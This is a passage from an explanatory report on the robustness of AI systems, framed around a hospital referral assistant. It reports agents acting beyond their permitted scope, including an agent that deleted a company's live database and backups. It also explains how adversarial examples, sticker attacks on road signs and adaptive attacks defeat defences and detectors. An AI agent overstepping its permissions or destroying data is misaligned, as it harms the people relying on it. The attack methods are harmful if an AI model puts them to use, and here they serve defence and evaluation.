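How bad an image looks is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. Saxena and colleagues applied 49 kinds of change to images, most of them at three strengths. On MMBench, a severe loss of brightness lowered the models' scores by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling an image to enlarge it and from stretching parts of it. Roughly two thirds to nine tenths of the mild corruptions, depending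 on the model, lowered scores by a point or less, so a good average can hide a few severe failures. The study tested models that anyone can download, with at most 30 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may do better.

### Typing errors, spacing and tone in medical messages

*The Medium is the Message*, a 2025 study by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, tested whether changes to a patient's message that have no medical meaning alter the treatment advice language models give. The researchers used 61 questions attached to GPT-4-generated summaries of cancer patients, and 147 health questions from the online forum Reddit. They changed each message in nine ways and gave all the versions to four models: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. For each answer, they recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get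 a test or other resource.

Language models vary their answers even when the message stays the same, so the researchers asked about the unaltered messages repeatedly and subtracted the variation they found. The figures below are percentage points above that background level, averaged over the models and both sets of questions.

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
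|---|---|---|
| Colourful, emphatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The right-hand column matters more for safety, because it covers patients who clinicians judged to need more care. Typing errors often changed the advice but did not clearly shift it towards less care. Emphatic language did, which is worrying in a tool that frightened people will use. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models also made about 7 per cent more errors for women than for men. In a separate test on 1,333 clinical cases, the accuracy of the models' diagnoses fell by about 7 per cent on average.

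The study by Gourabathina and colleagues has weaknesses. A Llama model both made the changes of tone and classified the answers, and only 80 per cent of the cancer cases and 60 per cent of the forum posts had reliable clinical labels. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may answer more consistently.

People are not a perfect standard either. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave similar altered cases to 36 medical students. The students' decisions changed less than the models' when gender or tone was altered, but the students tended to agree with one another less than the models did. The students also recommended managing at home more often than the models, a difference of about 37 per cent. The models therefore started from a cautious position, so a shift towards recommending less care is less alarming than it would be in a system that already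 sent too many people home.

Part of the problem may be distribution shift. Abinitha Gourabathina, lead author on both studies, pointed out in MIT News that developers often train and test these models on medical exam questions, but people use them for quite different tasks. *The MedPerturb Dataset* cites an earlier study in which GPT-4's accuracy was 71 per cent on exam questions and 28 per cent on real patient records.

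### Agents with unclear instructions

An ambiguous request can do more damage if the system acts on it. An AI agent is a language model in a loop. The model outputs a command, a program called a harness runs it and returns the result, and the model outputs the next command. The referral assistant would become an agent if it could cancel appointments and order tests by itself.

Ji and colleagues tested agents on 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Each job had one safe action. The researchers wrote 32 versions of every instruction, some explicit and some vague about what to do, what to do it to, or how far the consequences could reach. The agents ran commands without anyone confirming them, and a program compared the system before and after each run to see what had changed.

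When the instruction named its target exactly, the agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 per cent of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest targets, such as "the old one" where several objects fitted, that share fell to 8.6 per cent, and in 75.1 per cent the agents acted on a wrong object. The agents acted about as often when a mistake could spread through a shared or live system (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent).

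In this study, agents overstepped a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs. About a third of the actions went wrong even with an exact target, so ambiguity does not explain all of the errors. Ji and colleagues used fairly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and caution that their rates do not predict incidents where people check the agent's commands.

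*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses on 48 tasks. With full instructions, the agents completed the task and kept to its rules in 76.5 per cent of runs. When the researchers left the rules out, the success rate was zero, but they still scored the runs against those rules, so a low rate was to be expected.

Vaguely worded rules make a fairer test, because the agents had some notice of a restriction. One scheduling task, for example, forbade clearly secret material but described certain tools for reading profiles as resources for the job. Under such rules, the agents completed 72.3 per cent of the tasks, but completed them without breaking the rules in only 33.7 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two best models with full instructions but came fourth of five on average when the instructions had gaps.

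Ji and colleagues also describe a real-world failure from 2026. An agent was reportedly working for the company PocketOS in a staging environment, a copy of a system where developers can try things out, but its instruction did not confine it to that copy. It deleted the company's live database and the backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. Nothing in the account suggests an attacker. Ji and colleagues blame the unclear instruction, but the agent's access rights seem at least as important, since a job in a staging environment should not require the power to delete live data.

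### Checking inputs before they reach the model

The simplest defence is to put an ordinary program between the sender and the model. It checks that the letter contains text, that the date of birth lies in the past, that the ECG file opens and that the names on the letter and the ECG match. If a check fails, the program reports what is wrong, whereas the model would give no error message.

Input validation works well for malformed inputs but catches little else. The newborn's letter and the request to cancel an old appointment both pass every check. Rejecting images that look bad is also unreliable. Going by the results of Saxena and colleagues, a limit on brightness would reject dark photographs that the model can read and let mildly blurred ones through. Repairs can also do harm, because enlarging a small photograph to the size the model expects involves the kind of resampling that did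 some of the worst damage in their tests.

Strict checks also reduce availability. A man with chest pressure should not have to wait while his doctor's practice works out why the hospital returned the letter.

### Training on varied data

Developers can also train the model to handle damaged inputs. They copy the training referrals, blur the ECGs and add typing errors to the letters, but keep the urgency levels the same. They then train the model on the copies alongside the originals, so the loss increases when the damage leads the model away from the right level. Altered copies don't help with groups of patients missing from the training data, such as newborns, so developers need to collect new data for them.

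This helps mostly with the kinds of damage the developers anticipated. Li and colleagues trained a large image model on their own six distortions, and its accuracy on images covered with stickers rose from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent. They did this to show that the images still contained enough information to be recognised, and they do not recommend it as a route to general robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe earlier work where training on one type of blur did not help with others. Li and colleagues also cite a 2021 finding that some popular methods of varying the training data did well on ImageNet-C only because the variations resembled those in the test.

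Adversarial logit pairing is a method of training networks to resist deliberately altered images. Researchers soon found ways around it, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a network trained with it changed its answers about 40 per cent less often under small, ordinary disturbances such as noise and snow. A defence that attackers can beat may therefore still help against accidents, but a supplier should not present its resistance to ordinary disturbances as evidence of security.

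### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector estimates how far a new input lies from the training data. In a common design, the developer runs each training referral through the model and stores the numbers that one of its inner layers computes. Similar referrals tend to produce similar numbers, so the detector measures how far a new referral's numbers from that layer are from the nearest stored ones. If the distance exceeds a limit, the software flags the referral.

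Choosing the limit is difficult when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 1 referral in 100 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80 per cent of those along with 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. A department with 100 referrals a day then gets, on average, about five false alarms and 0.8 real ones each day. The nurses will soon stop taking the alarms seriously. A looser limit produces fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar cases.

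The detector also misses differences that the model doesn't represent. A model trained only on letters about adults may never have learned to represent age precisely, so it may place the newborn's letter close to adult letters. The model may also handle an unusual letter correctly and make a mistake on an ordinary one with extra spaces, so distance doesn't measure error. If the hospital bought a general language model, it won't have the web text the model was first trained on and can measure distance only from its own referrals.

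### Abstention and conformal prediction

Abstention means the system withholds its answer and passes the case to a person. The simplest rule is to abstain whenever the model's highest percentage falls below a limit, say 80. This filters out many errors if the model gives higher percentages to right answers than to wrong ones. But the system would still answer for the photograph of lunch, at 83 per cent, and the hospital would not know from the rule how many of the remaining answers will be wrong.

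Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. Suppose the hospital has 99 recent referrals that were not used in training, and experienced nurses have given each its correct level. The hospital will tolerate an error rate of 10 per cent.

1. For each of these calibration cases, the software computes an error score, which is one minus the share that the model gave to the correct level. A score near 1 means that the model had almost ruled out the right answer.
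2. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. It takes as its threshold the score in position $\lceil(99+1)\times(1-0.10)\rceil=90$, so the 90th smallest.
4. For a new referral, it returns every level whose error score would not exceed the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every level to which the model gives at least 15 per cent.

| New referral | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Set returned |
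|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear letter, sharp ECG | 4% | 88% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 2 |
| Letter omits when the pain began | 8% | 47% | 33% | 9% | 3% | 2, 3 |
| Half a letter, blurred ECG | 18% | 23% | 22% | 20% | 17% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The guarantee assumes that the new referral comes from the same mix as the 99 calibration cases, so that the 100 cases could equally well have arrived in any order. Ignoring ties, the new error score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct level exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90 in 100. This holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model produces large sets.

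The 90 per cent is an average across all referrals, so it may not hold for a particular group. If 5 per cent of patients are having a heart attack, the sets could omit the correct level for all of them and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also does not apply separately to cases where the set contains a single level. A set with all five levels is always right, so if a fifth of referrals get one, the other sets need to be right only 87.5 per cent of the time.

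The guarantee fails when new cases stop resembling the calibration cases. Suppose the hospital opens its children's ward. The model handles children worse than adults, and four in ten of their referrals have an error score above 0.85, compared with one in ten for adults. The sets for children therefore contain the correct level only 60 per cent of the time. If half of all referrals now concern children, the overall rate drops to 75 per cent, while the screen still shows 90. The hospital can calibrate again with children's referrals if it notices the change and has nurses assign the correct levels.

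An attacker breaks the same assumption on purpose by looking for a letter where the model gives the correct level a probability below 15 per cent, so that the set leaves that level out.

### Passing the case to a person

Abstention helps only if somebody pays attention to the cases the system hands over. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but people who almost always click "yes" may well approve a harmful one.

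The way a case is presented can also affect a person's judgment. In the MedPerturb study, the medical students recommended fewer resources and more self-care when a language model had turned the case into a conversation or a summary. They agreed with one another least when they read summaries. A nurse who takes over an uncertain referral should therefore get the doctor's original letter.

An agent can abstain by asking a question, and the harness strongly affects whether it does. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked for clarification in 31.8 per cent of runs in its own company's harness and 10.5 per cent in another. The agents they tested asked more often when the target was unclear, but hardly more often when a mistake would do greater damage.

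Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to such questions would help. Wherever an agent had asked one, they replaced its result with the result the same system got when given full instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent on tasks with a missing goal, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent on tasks with missing rules, because the agents seldom asked about rules they had no hint of.

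### Redundancy and safe fallback states

Redundancy means adding a second safeguard that should fail for different reasons. The hospital could run a fixed rule alongside the model, such as giving at least level 2 to any adult whose letter mentions chest pain, and use the more urgent of the two results. If the model and the rule each independently miss 5 per cent of urgent cases, together they miss only 0.25 per cent.

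Independent safeguards are hard to get. Two language models that learned from much the same web text may well make the same mistake when they read the same blurred photograph. The fixed rule makes different mistakes, but it would miss the man whose doctor wrote "pressure in his chest" instead of "chest pain". At PocketOS, the backups gave no protection because the same agent could delete them.

A system enters its fallback state when a check fails or a detector raises an alarm. The referral assistant could stop proposing levels, put the letter at the top of a nurse's queue, mark it as unassessed and record the reason. Leaving the level blank might be dangerous, because the waiting-list software could sort blanks to the bottom. Giving every such case level 1 would work for one blurred ECG, but if the scanner breaks and sixty arrive in a morning, the real emergencies will be lost among them.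 The hospital therefore needs enough staff who can still sort referrals without the assistant. A self-driving car can stop safely in a car park but not in the fast lane of a motorway.

For agents, Ji and colleagues recommend a barrier in the operating system that intercepts destructive commands and either blocks them or requires outside confirmation, whatever the model proposes. Their results suggest installing it first where agents change running services and infrastructure. On the two groups of tasks of this kind, agents exceeded the permitted scope in 59.8 and 77.2 per cent of runs, compared with at most 37.6 per cent on the other groups. The barrier fails if its list of destructive commands has a gap, or if the person confirming commands no longer reads them. Backups under a separate account that the agent cannot use would survive both failures.

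## Inputs altered to make a model misjudge them

The altered input in an evasion attack, called an adversarial example, can look far less damaged than a blurred photograph that the model classifies correctly, because the attacker chooses the alteration for its effect on the model.

Let $x$ be an ECG photograph written as a list of pixel values, $y$ the correct urgency level and $f$ the model. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

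$$\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq y.$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ sets how large the change may be. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong level, while a targeted attack must produce the wrong level the attacker chose, such as level 1 for a patient who could wait.

The bars around $\delta$ stand for a norm, which is a measure of size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing each of 10,000 values by 0.03 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.03 and an $\ell_2$ norm of 3.

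*Security of AI-Systems* (2022) warns that norms match human vision poorly. The Federal Office for Information Security wrote this study of attacks and defences with researchers from two Fraunhofer institutes and the testing company TÜViT. A glaring change to a few pixels can have a small norm, while a slight rotation of a photograph can have a large one even though the picture looks much the same. Researchers keep using norms mainly because "a change nobody would notice" is too vague for a computer to search for or another tester to reproduce.

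### Ten thousand small changes

A very simple model can show why chosen changes do much more harm than random ones. Suppose it reads an ECG photograph of 100 by 100 grey pixels, which gives 10,000 values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each value by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and a constant, and calls the case urgent if the total is above zero. For one patient the total is 1.

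Now every pixel changes by 0.03, which is about 8 of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each change moves the total by $0.01\times0.03=0.0003$, up or down.

If chance decides whether each pixel gets lighter or darker, most of the movements cancel out. The typical shift in the total is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000}\times0.0003=0.03,$$

so the patient's total stays close to 1. An attacker who knows the weights darkens the pixels with positive weights and lightens the ones with negative weights. All the movements then go the same way, and the total falls by

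$$10{,}000\times0.0003=3.$$

It drops from 1 to −2, and the model no longer classifies the case as urgent. The two altered photographs differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel.

The attacker's advantage over chance is the square root of the number of values, here 100. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the advantage is nearly 390.

A supplier might test this model by adding random changes of 0.03 to the ECG and checking whether the answer stays the same. The probability that one such test lowers the total by 1 or more is below $10^{-241}$, so the supplier would almost certainly never see a failure, however many tests it ran. Passing tests with random noise is good evidence that a model can handle dirty lenses and poor cameras, but it does not show that the model can resist an attacker.

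Many real image models behave roughly like a simple sum when a picture changes only slightly. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review and testing tool by an independent researcher, Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2015 that this behavior is enough to fool deep networks.

### Signals that people do not see

One reason training might produce the simple model's weights is that they help it classify patients correctly. Suppose that in urgent cases each pixel with a positive weight is on average 0.015 lighter than in other cases, and each pixel with a negative weight 0.015 darker, while single pixels vary from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 0.25. One pixel alone would then sort patients correctly about 51 per cent of the time, but if the pixels vary independently, the weighted sum of all 10,000 would do so 99.9 per cent of the time. No nurse could see this pattern,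 but training would favour it because using it reduces the loss. Changing each pixel by 0.03 in the opposite direction more than reverses the pattern.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real image models are vulnerable for this reason. They define a feature as any function $\varphi$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

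$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\varphi(x)\big]>0.$$

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst change available:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A non-robust feature is one that meets only the condition for usefulness. Ordinary training does not distinguish non-robust features from robust ones, because the loss depends only on the unaltered images.

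One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The researchers took a training picture, say of a dog, altered it slightly until an ordinary model called it a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole collection, so most of the labels would have looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new model on the altered pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

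| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The bottom row, for labels changed to a fixed wrong class, has the lowest figures but is the better evidence. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that with random target classes, a little of the visible content may still have leaked into the labels. With a fixed wrong class, every dog might be labelled "cat", so a model that learned from what people can see would call dogs cats in the test and score close to zero. The new model scored 43.7 per cent, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds for normal pictures.

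In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures so that they contained mainly the features used by a model already hardened against attacks. A new model given ordinary training on these pictures was fairly accurate even under attack. When they used the features of an ordinary model instead, the new model was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks.

The theory also explains transfer, where an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Two models that learn from similar pictures will pick up similar faint signals. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original model.

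Other researchers had blamed overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns from a limited training set. The relabelling experiment is evidence against overfitting as the main cause, because chance patterns would not help with new pictures. Others blame geometry, because many small changes can add up when an input has thousands of values, as they did in the ECG example. This account is compatible with the one about features, since it explains how the attacker's changes accumulate but not why the model gives weight to those pixels.

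Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) challenge this view more directly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They suspected that the non-robust features were shortcuts that help only when a model learns from labels. To test this, they also trained models by methods that need no labels, such as contrastive learning, in which the model learns to match two altered copies of the same picture, and diffusion, in which it learns to remove noise. They then trained a simple classifier on top of each model.

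On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, pictures containing only non-robust features gave 64.5 per cent of the normal accuracy when the model learned from labels, 14.1 per cent with diffusion and 7.4 per cent with contrastive learning. Pictures containing only robust features gave between 77 and 88 per cent with all three methods. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for a model trained by one method rarely fooled a model trained by another. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor trigger, which a model can use for classification even though it is meaningless.

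This is a good reason to doubt that the faint signals are deep facts about dogs and cats. The question matters less to a hospital whose supplier trained the assistant on labels, because that model relies on the signals either way. It matters more for defence, because if the problem is in the data, a developer can try to remove the fragile signals from it. Li and colleagues found that the supposedly robust pictures gave little protection against stronger attacks or with other training methods, so they want developers to combine adversarial training across several methods.

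The Bundesregierung based its case for information security partly on the claim that AI systems often use different features from those a person would use, which creates vulnerabilities that people find hard to recognise. For image classifiers, both sides of this dispute support the claim that the features differ, but this difference explains only some of the vulnerabilities. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have other weaknesses, and they cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that exploit no such features. The experiments used small pictures and networks from 2019 or shortly after, so they are weak evidence about a model that reads doctors' letters.

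This also affects explainability, which the government wanted as an aid to security. If a model's answer depends on 10,000 faint differences in brightness, an explanation that points to a shape on the ECG would be easy to understand but wrong. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers have to change how they train a model before they can explain it both accurately and in terms people understand.

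### Stickers on road signs

An attacker needs access to the image file to change pixel values directly. To fool a passing car, an attacker has to alter the road sign itself, and the alteration has to work from many distances and angles. Such alterations are usually easy to see, but a driver may mistake them for graffiti.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 that used stickers or printed posters to fool sign-recognition models. Some made a sign invisible to the model, and others made the model detect a sign that was not there. Most of the studies tested research models. RP2, a sticker attack from 2018, had a reported success rate of 63.5 per cent in one set-up but only 18.9 per cent when the stickers were used against a model they had not been designed for.

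*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions, and describes this as the first successful physical attack of its kind. The attack did not require access to the system's model.

In a study that appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2025, Wang and colleagues tested how far such results carry over to cars on the market. They borrowed or rented four cars from 2023 and 2024, all from popular brands in the United States. With help from the original researchers, they rebuilt three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE). They designed stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs, using two public recognition models because the cars' own models are secret. Not every car recognises both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model.

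The researchers drove towards each sign three times at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park in afternoon sunshine. When the signs had no stickers, the cars recognised them every time.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations in which it fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Overall, 6.67 per cent of the combinations worked, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. But the two that worked did so in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. FTE, which had the best published figures, including a success against an unnamed commercial vehicle, failed completely. Results on research models are therefore of little use for judging whether a particular product is vulnerable or safe.

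Part of the reason may be that a car remembers signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. Suppose there are five such moments and the sticker works at each with a probability of one half, independently of the others. It then hides the sign with a probability of

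$$0.5^5\approx 3\%.$$

A car that remembers the signs it has detected is harder to fool by hiding a real sign, but more vulnerable to a poster that imitates one, because the poster needs to succeed only once. If it has five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1-0.5^5\approx 97\%$. When this memory is taken into account, the success rates of some attacks fall from the published 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker has full access to the model.

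Memory cannot be the whole explanation. The stickers fooled only one car, which stores stop signs in memory, and never fooled the one car that doesn't. Differences between the secret models and the public ones seem at least as likely to matter.

The study doesn't show that 93 per cent of attacks on cars will fail. On the cars, it tested only attempts to hide signs, which its own analysis suggests are harder than other attacks. Three runs are also very few, since a sticker that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing all three. A determined attacker would rent the target car and keep changing the sticker until it worked, which the researchers did not do. Their estimate that the results apply to at least a third of sign-recognising cars sold in the United States is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model each from four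 of them.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training is the defence that the BSI study considers most feasible. It recommends that developers consider it for every model that receives inputs from outside. Instead of the ordinary loss, training reduces the loss on the worst change the attacker could make:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

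In adversarial training, the program takes a small batch of training images and alters them to make the current model misclassify them. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the model classifies the altered images more accurately, using their correct labels. Each batch needs a new attack because the model has changed since the last one. If each attack takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

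Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, as the ECG example shows. Suppose the photograph shows a plain bump in the curve as well as the faint differences in brightness. The bump gives the right answer in 90 per cent of cases, and no change of 0.03 per pixel can hide it. A model trained in the ordinary way relies on the faint differences, because they are right 99.9 per cent of the time, but an attacker can make that model wrong almost every time. Adversarial training makes the model ignore the faint differences and use the bump, so it is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not anyone attacks.

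Which model is better depends on how common attacks are. With these invented numbers, the hardened model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter at least about one photograph in ten. A hospital that expects one forged ECG a year would do better to keep the accurate model and have someone check where its photographs come from. The hardened model would clearly be better for a system that filters malicious uploads, where most of the inputs that matter come from attackers.

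Making a model more robust need not reduce its accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust model exists, but ordinary training still finds a fragile one. More training data can also help. According to the BSI study, the additional data need not be labelled, but it takes very large amounts to make a measurable difference. The study advises developers to give accuracy and robustness equal importance. That seems too simple as a general rule, because the right balance depends heavily on who might attack.

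The developer also has to choose the norm and the limit $\varepsilon$ before training, and the protection depends on both. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the altered picture may really resemble another class, so the model learns from wrong labels. According to the study, this is a particular danger with tabular data, where a small change to one entry can mean a different patient. If the developer trains against only one norm, the model may remain vulnerable to changes that are small under another norm. However, in the BSI project's own experiments with CIFAR-10 and with chest X-rays for recognising COVID-19, adversarial training could still give some protection against attacks based on a different norm.

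Making a model robust to one kind of attack gives it only limited protection against others. Talluri summarises a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing against the attack that damaged each of them most.

### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack may find a change that the training attack missed. Formal verification can give one by proving that no change within the limit alters the answer. But in 2022 the BSI study put the maximum network size for a complete proof at about six layers and 10,000 neurons (a network's small computing units), or 100,000 neurons with specially adapted training. A referral assistant built on a large language model is too large for such a proof.

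Randomised smoothing works for models of any size. The software makes many copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If $\eta$ is noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel, the smoothed model is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

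Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least $p$, with $p$ above one half. Then no change with an $\ell_2$ norm smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed model's answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. For $p=0.9$ it gives 1.28, so with a noise level of 0.5 the certified radius is $0.5\times1.28\approx0.64$.

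The noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph, and changing the photograph moves the whole cloud. If the boundary between "urgent" and "not urgent" is flat and 90 per cent of the cloud lies on the urgent side, the centre of the cloud is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the boundary. An attacker has to move the cloud that far before half the copies cross over. Mathematicians can prove that no other shape of boundary would let a shorter move succeed, so the developer doesn't need to know how the model works inside.

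Random noise can give a guarantee here, even though passing a test with random noise proved nothing about attackers, because the amount of noise is different. In the ECG example, a noise level of 0.5 leaves the patient's total above zero in 97.7 per cent of copies, which certifies a radius of 1. The attack that changed every pixel by 0.03 has an $\ell_2$ norm of 3, so it lies outside the radius and does not contradict the certificate. If an attacker spreads a change of norm 0.64 evenly over 10,000 pixels, each pixel changes by only 0.0064, and the noise that guards against this change is nearly 80 times as large.

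This makes large radii very hard to certify. To certify a radius of 3 at the same noise level, the software would have to show that the answer changes in no more than about one noisy copy in a billion, which would take about seven billion copies of a single photograph. Raising the noise level to 2.3 instead, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, would make the ECG almost unreadable.

The guarantee concerns whether the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have a certificate too. It applies only to the smoothed model, so a hospital that switches to the original model for speed loses the protection. The software estimates $p$ from a sample of copies, so the certificate itself has a small chance of being wrong. The noise also tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary photographs.

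A robustness certificate does not cover most physical attacks. For example, a sticker that turns one per cent of the pixels from black to white has an $\ell_2$ norm of 10, even though anyone can still read the sign. The certificate also does not cover someone submitting another patient's ECG. A buyer who reads "certified robust" in a brochure should therefore ask for the norm, the radius and the share of test images certified at that radius.

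### Why published defences kept failing

Without a certificate, a developer must rely on tests, and for years those tests were too easy. Many published defences stopped the attacks that existed at the time but failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence.

Gradient masking is the most common reason a defense against adversarial examples looks more effective than it is. Many attacks compute how the model's score would respond to a small change in each pixel. If a developer adds a step that rounds the pixel values before they reach the model, a very small change no longer affects the score, so the attack can't compute which way to change the pixels and fails. An attacker who knows about the rounding can still produce adversarial examples by computing the direction of change without that step or by preparing the picture on a similar model. A developer who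 tests only with the blocked attack may therefore wrongly report that the model has no weak spots.

Talluri's review describes how later tests undermined published defences. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, a method of training one network on the softened output probabilities of another. The following year, Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from one leading conference and traced their apparent success to gradient masking. In 2020, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and used it to test more than 50 defended models. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

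RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, is based on AutoAttack. Its standard test on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8/255, almost exactly the 0.03 in the ECG example. The ranking has made it much harder to publish inflated figures, but a fixed set of attacks has weaknesses too. Talluri cites a newer attack that did more damage than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. In his own tests of leading models from the ranking, accuracy under the worst of several types of change was 23.5 points lower than the average over those types. That number needs confirmation because his paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, but it fits the results of Dai and colleagues.

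Defences were still failing in this way in 2025. Diffusion-based purification had looked promising. Before a picture reaches the model, an image generator adds noise to it and then removes the noise, to try to remove the attacker's changes too. Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests had computed the effect of pixel changes incorrectly and had judged each picture by a single random run. With both mistakes corrected, the protection collapsed, even in versions that took a majority vote over several runs. According to Talluri, another group confirmed this independently. In the same year, researchers found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can also mask gradients under certain settings and so appear stronger than it is.

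Attackers can also get around detectors. The German government wanted developers to consider attack detection, and the BSI study recommends it as a second line of defence. But if a detector looks for a certain trait in the input, the attacker can search for an input that both fools the model and lacks that trait. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods in 2017, and the BSI study lists another successful attack of this kind from 2021.

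Attackers have an advantage because they can study a defence for as long as they like once the developer has released it. The BSI study accepts that an attacker who knows everything about the defences will eventually succeed, and that a defence can only raise the effort required. This suggests that the mandatory standard the government wanted should test a system against skilled attackers who know the defence and have a stated budget, rather than only against last year's attacks. The supplier would then report how far the attackers got.

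Such tests are expensive because they need experts, though AI may eventually do some of the work. A 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, again in Talluri's summary, measured how well language-model agents could break published defences. The agent that did best on purpose-written exercises solved 75 per cent of them but broke only 13 per cent of the defences in their original research code. A stronger language model solved 54 per cent of the exercises and broke 21 per cent of the defences. Newer models will probably do better, which would lower the cost of both thorough testing by suppliers and adaptive attacks by anyone else.

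Until then, a hospital can make attacks harder by limiting the number of attempts and returning only the urgency level, without the percentages behind it. Neither measure stops someone who prepares the photograph on a similar model at home. The attack is likely to transfer better the more closely that model resembles the hospital's.

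## Instructions hidden in what a language model reads

An attacker who wants to mislead the referral assistant with an altered ECG needs a similar model and a program that computes the right pixel changes. Using the doctor's letter is easier, because anyone who can write a letter can try giving the assistant instructions in it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

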